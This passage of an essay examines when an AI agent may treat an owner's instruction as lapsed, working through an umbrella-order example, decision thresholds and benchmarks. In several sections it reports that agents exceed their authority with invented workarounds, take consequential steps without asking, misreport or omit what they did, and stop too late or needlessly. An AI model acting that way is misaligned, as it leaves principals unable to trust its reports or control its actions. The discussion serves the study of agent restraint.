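In a company, it may also be unclear who we should imagine learning the news. A buyer might place an order that a finance director approved under a policy written by the board. If only the buyer had known about the festival, the order might have gone through anyway. The natural choice is to imagine the news reaching whoever had authority to issue the instruction, through the procedure they actually used. This doesn't remove voting cycles, but a committee can remove them by voting on the condition along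 with the order ("500 umbrellas, provided the festival goes ahead"), or by naming one member whose view the agent should estimate if something changes.

### Checking with the principal afterwards

When the owner gets home, the agent can ask her whether she would have placed the order, but by then she knows how things turned out. If the agent cancelled the order and it rained for a month, she may sincerely say that she would have wanted the umbrellas, but if the month was dry, she may praise the agent's good sense.

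Jonathan Baron and John Hershey studied this effect in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one case, a doctor decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve the man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. Students rated the decision more favourably when they read that the man survived than when they read that he died, although the risk was the same and the students knew everything relevant that the doctor had known. Baron and Hershey found the same pattern in five studies, which also covered gambles for money. The participants they asked generally thought that outcomes shouldn't affect their ratings.

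There is little reason to expect the owner to do better than those students, who were judging someone else's decision, because she has to report what she herself would have decided with her own money at stake. Neither she nor the agent can rerun her decision. She also learns what happened from the agent, which may choose facts that make its own decision look sensible.

This matters most if developers train agents on such answers. Suppose an agent correctly cancels 100 lapsed orders, and in 30 cases unexpected rain makes the owner wish it hadn't. If all 30 owners then say they would have ordered, training will count those 30 correct cancellations as mistakes. The agent will get better at guessing which purchases turn out well without getting better at judging which instructions have lapsed.

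For a better check, the agent could show the owner the facts as they stood on Friday and ask what she would have ordered, before revealing what it did. This works only if she hasn't already heard about the weather or seen the storeroom. The agent should also ask about a random sample of instructions, because owners mostly complain about the ones that went badly. If it wrote down its estimates in advance, it can then see whether owners say they would have kept about a quarter of the orders it rated at 0.24. The two towns show the limit of this check, since owners are predicting their own choices and no experiment can confirm those predictions.

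### The estimator's own views

The weaker the evidence about the owner, the more the agent's estimate depends on its own assumptions. The umbrella calculation started by giving each possible reason a probability of 0.5. An agent that thinks sensible shopkeepers never hold much stock might instead give the festival a starting probability of 0.9, which lowers the answer from 0.24 to about 0.08. One that thinks bulk buying is normal might start the festival at 0.1, which raises the answer to about 0.71. Given the same order and formula, each agent would report its own result as what the owner would have wanted.

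Lawyers have long raised this objection to Posner's imaginative reconstruction of what legislators wanted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Interpretation*, Justice Antonin Scalia often argued that judges are more likely to follow their personal preferences if they use any method other than textualism, which ties them to the words of the law. Easterbrook doubted that more than a handful of living judges could put themselves in the minds of past legislators with any accuracy.

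The legal scholar John Manning stresses that statutes are often compromises. A detail that looks odd may be what one side demanded in return for its votes, and a judge who overrides it to serve the statute's general purpose may undo the bargain. An order for umbrellas can reflect a bargain too. The owner may have agreed to buy 500 at once because the supplier had done her a favour, and the agent would not guess that from a model of festival crowds.

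Ronald Dworkin objected on different grounds in *Law's Empire* (1986). Before judges can reconstruct what a legislature intended, they have to decide whose states of mind count, whether to look at hopes or expectations, and how to combine them. Judges can't settle those questions from history, so they have to rely on their own political convictions. Dworkin thought they should use those convictions openly to find the best reading of the text, whereas Scalia concluded that they should keep to the text.

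Posner anticipated part of this in his 1983 article. He wrote that an irresponsible judge will twist any method to get the result he wants, and a stupid one will do the same without noticing. But he thought an honest and reasonably intelligent judge would do better by imagining the legislators than by applying mechanical rules. This is a fair answer to Scalia, since a wilful judge can choose a convenient dictionary definition as easily as a convenient intention. It is less reassuring about honest judges who attribute their own views to the imagined legislators without noticing.

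AI agents may have the same weakness. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024), Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues had language models play Democrats and Republicans debating American politics. The characters tended to drift towards the opinions the model expresses by default. When the researchers trained the model to express different opinions, the characters shifted accordingly, which is good evidence that the opinions came from the model.

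Those models are now old, and newer ones seem to drift less when given specific information, such as the real first views in Pohl and colleagues' study. A model can also err by making everyone seem average, as happened with the digital twins, whose answers barely tracked those of the people they represented.

Judges differ from one another, so an appeal court can correct one judge's bias. But thousands of shops might use copies of the same model. If that model is biased against holding large stocks, it will cancel too many large orders in all of them, and checking with a second copy won't help much because it has the same bias.

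A better approach is to run the umbrella calculation from several starting assumptions. If the answers range from 0.08 to 0.71, the owner's records aren't enough to decide the question. If the owner gave the festival as her reason, the answer stays near 0.05 whatever the starting assumption. The agent could also note, before each test, what it would do if the shop were its own. If the orders it declares lapsed are nearly always ones it already disliked, it is probably relying on its own preferences.

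## What the agent should do with the answer

The umbrella agent estimated what the same owner would have done had she known about the festival, and put the probability that her order still stands at 0.24. What it should do on Friday also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be for her.

### From a probability to a decision

If the order has lapsed and the agent places it anyway, the owner pays $4,000 for umbrellas that would resell for $1,000, so she loses $3,000. If the order stands and the agent doesn't place it, suppose she loses $1,000 in profit and goodwill. Let p be the probability that the order stands. The expected loss is (1 − p) × $3,000 from placing the order and p × $1,000 from holding off. These are equal at p = 0.75, so the agent should place the order only if p is higher. At p = 0.24, the expected losses are $2,280 for ordering and $240 for holding off.

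More generally, if wrongly acting costs A and wrongly holding off costs H, acting is better when

p > A / (A + H)

An agent that placed the order whenever it was more likely than not to stand would often choose badly. At p = 0.6 the order probably stands, but placing it has an expected loss of $1,200, compared with $600 for holding off.

The agent may have a third option. Suppose the supplier will reserve the umbrellas for $100 until the owner gets back and can decide for herself. If the delay does no harm, reserving them costs $100 whether or not the order still applies.

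| Probability that the order stands | Place the order | Hold off | Reserve | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $2,850 | $50 | $100 | Hold off |
| 0.24 | $2,280 | $240 | $100 | Reserve |
| 0.71 | $870 | $710 | $100 | Reserve |
| 0.98 | $60 | $980 | $100 | Place the order |

Reserving is best for any probability between 0.10 and about 0.967, so the agent rarely needs a precise estimate. Its estimates ranged from 0.08 to 0.71, depending on its starting assumptions about the owner. This wide range is still useful, because reserving costs only $20 more than holding off at 0.08 and saves $610 at 0.71.

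The losses are estimates too, and they can matter as much as the probability. If letting the hotel down would cost the shop a contract worth $10,000, the threshold for placing the order falls from 0.75 to about 0.23. If the agent couldn't make a reservation, the test would then narrowly favor placing the order, even though the agent thinks the instruction has probably lapsed. An agent that dislikes large stocks could also get the answer it prefers by underestimating what the owner would lose without them, so it should vary the losses as well as the probabilities before relying on the result.

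### Acts that can't be undone and delays that do harm

If the supplier accepts returns for a $200 fee, wrongly placing the order costs $200 instead of $3,000. The threshold falls to about 0.17, so the agent should order at 0.24 if the supplier doesn't offer a reservation. The owner probably wouldn't object, since she can send the umbrellas back.

An irreversible act can instead raise the threshold. Suppose the owner told the agent to delete last year's customer records on Friday, and on Wednesday a customer threatens to sue. Deleting records that a court will want might cost her $50,000, while keeping them until she returns might cost $10 in storage. The agent would have to be more than 99.98% sure that the instruction stood before deleting anything. No issuance model is that accurate, so in practice the agent should hold off on an act like this after any relevant news.

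Waiting can also do harm. Suppose the hotel needs the umbrellas by Saturday, so waiting for the owner would lose $800 of the $1,000 at stake if the order stands. The expected loss from reserving is then $100 + p × $800, or $292 when p is 0.24, so the agent does better to hold off. Reserving is best only when p is between 0.50 and about 0.76. If the delay would lose the full $1,000, the reservation is worthless, and the agent should either order or hold off.

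### Brake or licence

Suppose the agent concludes that the owner would not have ordered 500 umbrellas. It could treat that conclusion only as a reason to suspend her instruction, or also as permission to carry out the instruction she would have given instead, such as an order for 150 umbrellas.

Recognizing that an order no longer fits is usually much easier than working out what should replace it. The agent is 76% sure that the umbrella order has lapsed. If it has, the owner might have wanted 150 umbrellas, a crate of sun hats, a stall at another fair, or nothing. If these are equally likely, each has only a 0.76 × 0.25 = 0.19 chance of being right.

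The agent is also more predictable if finding that an instruction has lapsed only allows it to stop, and not to do something else instead. The owner knows that she will come home either to the umbrellas she ordered or to an explanation of why they aren't there. If the agent could choose a different action, she would have little idea what to expect. The agent would also have a reason to find that instructions had lapsed, because each such finding would give it new powers.

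Soto (2026), in *When One Task Becomes Another*, warns about agents that keep a legitimate goal but invent workarounds that exceed the authority they were given for it. Soto proposes that when a task changes materially, something outside the agent should decide whether the new action is allowed, because the agent's drive to finish shouldn't decide that. This suits a company whose software can refer the decision to a manager, but the umbrella agent has no manager to ask, so under this proposal it can only stop.

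Reserving the umbrellas doesn't break the rule, even though the owner never mentioned a reservation. She authorised the agent to spend $4,000 on them, and paying $100 to hold them keeps that purchase available without making it. She can still buy all 500, fewer or none, whereas buying 150 would take away some of those choices.

The case against the limit is strongest when doing nothing is also disastrous. Suppose builders are about to take the roof off the storeroom, and the owner has told the agent to have $10,000 of stock moved from there to the basement on Friday. On Thursday the town issues a flood warning. If the agent follows the instruction, the stock will be flooded, and if it only suspends the instruction, the stock will be left in the rain. The owner would obviously have told it to move everything upstairs. An agent that let the stock spoil because nobody had mentioned upstairs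 would be applying the limit too strictly.

English courts have long allowed for such emergencies under the doctrine of "agency of necessity". In *Great Northern Railway v Swaffield* (1874), nobody collected a horse from the station, so the railway paid for a stable and recovered the cost from the owner. But in *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), the railway had to pay damages for selling spoiling tomatoes without asking their owner, because it could have contacted him.

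A narrow exception therefore seems right. If the agent can't reach the owner and waiting would cause a serious loss, it may take a modest step to protect what she has, provided that almost any owner would want it and she can reverse it later. Moving the stock upstairs meets these conditions, but buying sun hats doesn't, because missing out on a profit isn't an emergency and many owners wouldn't want the hats.

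Prohibitions need different treatment, because suspending one frees the agent to act. Suppose the owner said never to spend more than $5,000 without asking her, and a bankrupt rival then offers $10,000 worth of stock for $6,000. She might well have raised the limit if she had known about the offer. But if the test could suspend the limit, it would authorize the purchase after all. The agent should keep to the limit and, if it can, persuade the rival to hold the stock until she is back.

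### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 Model Spec, called for good judgement in situations that instructions don't explicitly address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Most of the Spec's examples favour restraint.

Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a case in which a user has allowed the model to pay a supplier's recurring invoices of under $5,000 without asking. If the supplier's bank details change, the model must stop. The permission's wording still covers the payment, but fraudsters who pose as suppliers often begin by announcing a new account, and a user who knew about the change would probably want to check it. The permission is then very close to a lapsed instruction.

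The Spec is also strict about limits. Before booking a business trip to London, for example, the model has to agree with the user on a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline. Clubic reports that the model must never exceed those limits, even when doing so would serve the user's interests. In another example, a user tells the model to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, but customer service makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family, so it has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay the fee.

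In one example quoted by thezvi, a user asks for chicken pad thai, and an old confirmation email mentions a severe peanut allergy. Under the Spec, the model should ask before ordering whether to add a note about the allergy. It would be a mistake to order without mentioning the allergy or to add the note without asking. The email is therefore a reason to pause, but not permission to change the order. thezvi thinks the example is poorly chosen, because someone with that allergy would be unlikely to order pad thai at all. The umbrella agent would also find this approach hard to copy, because if the user couldn't answer, the model would have to choose between ordering a dangerous meal, adding a note the user hadn't requested, and not ordering.

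Sometimes the purpose of an instruction is clear enough that the model doesn't need to ask. Suppose a user tells the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse. If the user later asks for a chocolate cake, the model checks once and orders it if the user confirms. According to Clubic, it should order cupcakes for a child's class without asking, presumably because the user was worried about impulse orders, not cake in general.

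OpenAI has its model consider how a user might respond to relevant information, and Anthropic has its model consider what an operator would most plausibly want. Both companies use a counterfactual about the principal, but neither tests whether that person would have given the same instruction. According to thezvi's extract, OpenAI's approach also covers instructions from developers and OpenAI itself.

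In nearly all of these examples, someone is available to answer. The closest rule for an agent with no one to ask may be in the 2025 Model Spec, where OpenAI told models to default to inaction when two of the highest-ranking principles conflicted. That is sensible when safety rules conflict, but an agent that followed the same rule here would leave the stock in the rain.

The current Spec also gives users more say over side effects. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that controlling and communicating side effects is now a user-level principle, with clearer guidance on authorisation. thezvi notes that it used to be a root-level rule, and that users can explicitly override user-level principles. An owner could therefore tell an agent in advance which side effects she will accept. These documents describe OpenAI's aims, and CNA reports that OpenAI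 says its current models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

### How well agents hold back

An agent that never acted would pass any test that only rewarded restraint. *AgentAbstain* avoids this by using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail of the request, the tools or the environment. The agent should act in one and hold back in the other, and it gets credit only if it does both. Always acting or always refusing scores 0%, and choosing at random without looking at the task scores at most 25%.

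Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, with 59.5%, and 13 of the others scored below 50%. The models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so current ones may do better. But a model's ability to hold back had little to do with how good it was at completing tasks, which is some reason not to assume that greater general ability will be enough.

The agents were often cautious too late. An agent asked to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one would cancel first, find that no such seat was available, and then report that it couldn't rebook. *AgentAbstain* calls this "post-hoc abstention". An umbrella agent would do the same if it paid the supplier before telling the owner that it had doubts about the festival.

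In 166 of the pairs, the agent could find the reason to hold back in the request or the list of tools. In the other 97, it had to discover the reason while working, for example when a tool failed, two records conflicted or a new risk appeared. None of the benchmark's eight categories is specifically about lapsed instructions. A test of lapsed instructions could give two agents the same umbrella order and the same festival news, and vary only whether the owner's emails mentioned a festival stall or a hotel.

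Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's "informed abstention", the structured pause described earlier, is a practical way to build a brake. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian distinguish three gaps that should trigger a pause:

| Gap | When it arises | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The request lacks something the action requires | Asks for the missing detail |
| Verification | The action depends on something the agent can't confirm | Runs one limited check, then continues or hands over |
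| Authority | The action makes a binding commitment that the user hasn't clearly approved | States the consequences and asks for approval |

If a user says "give Sarah a bonus", the agent doesn't know which Sarah, how much or why. The umbrella order has no such gap, and the owner explicitly approved the purchase, so a system that checked only for missing details or approval would let it through. The order belongs in the verification row because the agent can't confirm that the owner's reason for buying still holds. The agent could search the owner's emails once for the word "festival" and, if it found nothing, hold off or reserve.

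Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want a company's policy, not the model's reading of a request, to determine which actions have enough impact to need approval. They tested their approach on 144 scenarios with seven model families and found that developers can adjust the balance between safety and usability. For lapsed instructions, the developer could set that balance using the losses in the formula above, so that the agent stops readily before a $4,000 payment but rarely before a $5 one.

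User complaints suggest that agents more often fail to stop when they should than stop unnecessarily. *Babysitting AI Agents* drew on 163,487 Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026. It counted 276 reports of agents taking consequential steps without asking and 81 of agents asking when they should have carried on. Violations of explicit instructions outnumbered failures to adapt to changed circumstances by about 25 to 1.

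The Reddit counts behind that ratio don't measure how common each problem is, so they don't show that developers should focus on disobedience and ignore lapsed instructions. When the researchers showed 73 experienced users short descriptions of the failures and asked which they had encountered, the answers had almost no correlation with the counts. Participants also judged the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. Complaints about disobedience are still a good reason to keep the brake narrow, because an owner who finds that her agent ignored her order will want to see a specific fact that justified it.

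### Reporting a suspended instruction

If the agent suspends an instruction without telling the owner, she will assume that the agent carried it out. She might promise the umbrellas to someone she meets on her trip, or come home on the day the hotel expects them and find an empty storeroom. She also won't know to correct the agent if it was wrong about the festival, so it may make the same mistake next year.

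In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6.2 models had failed to mention obstacles more often in two tests. An agent that skips the umbrella order and then reports that the week's purchasing is complete misleads its principal in the same way. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, 679 of the 6,623 reported failures, or about 10%, involved agents misstating what they had done. In one paraphrased complaint, an agent said it had updated 15 files, but the user later found that it had missed one.

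*AgentAbstain* counts an agent as having held back only if it explicitly refuses or asks for clarification. Stopping silently halfway through a task doesn't count, nor does going ahead while expressing doubts. This is a good standard for the umbrella agent too, although its explanation may not reach the owner for a week.

The agent should send the message as soon as it suspends the order, so that the owner gets it if she finds a signal. It might read: "I haven't ordered the 500 umbrellas. The town has cancelled the festival, and I couldn't tell whether you wanted them for that. I paid $100 to reserve them until you're back." She can then see which fact mattered, what the agent assumed, how much it spent and what she can still do. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also want a record of each pause that includes the condition that wasn't met, the agent's response and the result. With enough records,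 the owner could check whether the agent suspends too many orders or too few.

The agent should also report news that it considered and decided not to act on. If it places the order because the owner's emails mention the hotel, she will still want to know that the festival is off. If anyone else is counting on the purchase, the agent should tell them about any delay, as long as doing so doesn't reveal anything the owner would want to keep private.

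### What principals can add to an instruction

The owner can spare the agent most of this work by adding a few words to her instruction, and the most useful addition is usually a reason. If she adds "for the festival stall", the agent can hold off without paying for a reservation, and if she adds "for the hotel", it can order. A reason also helps with news nobody foresaw. An agent that knows about the stall will understand what to do if the festival shrinks to one afternoon or moves to another town.

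Conditions are clearer but cover only what the principal thought of. "Buy nothing if the festival is cancelled" settles what to do about a cancellation but not about a postponement. The owner can also state the alternative: "If it's cancelled, buy 50 for the shop." The agent then has her permission for the smaller order and doesn't need the test to justify it.

An expiry date limits the damage from instructions that everyone has forgotten. An owner who says "pay this supplier's invoices until the end of March" doesn't have to remember to withdraw the permission, and the agent doesn't have to work out in July whether she would still give it. Expiry dates suit standing permissions and temporary settings best. They can do harm when the instruction protects something. For example, an agent told to keep the alarm on until Sunday might switch it off while the owner is delayed at an airport.

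The owner can name a fallback contact, such as her business partner, so that the agent can ask instead of guessing. She should also say what the partner may decide, because someone who can confirm or cancel the order may not have the authority to replace it with a different one. She can then add a small budget for keeping options open and say what the agent should do if the partner doesn't answer either. A complete instruction might read: "Order 500 umbrellas on Friday at $8 each for the festival stall. If the festival is off, buy 50 for the shop. If anything else changes, ask Maria whether to go ahead. If you can't reach her, don't order, but you can spend up to $200 to hold the stock until I'm back."
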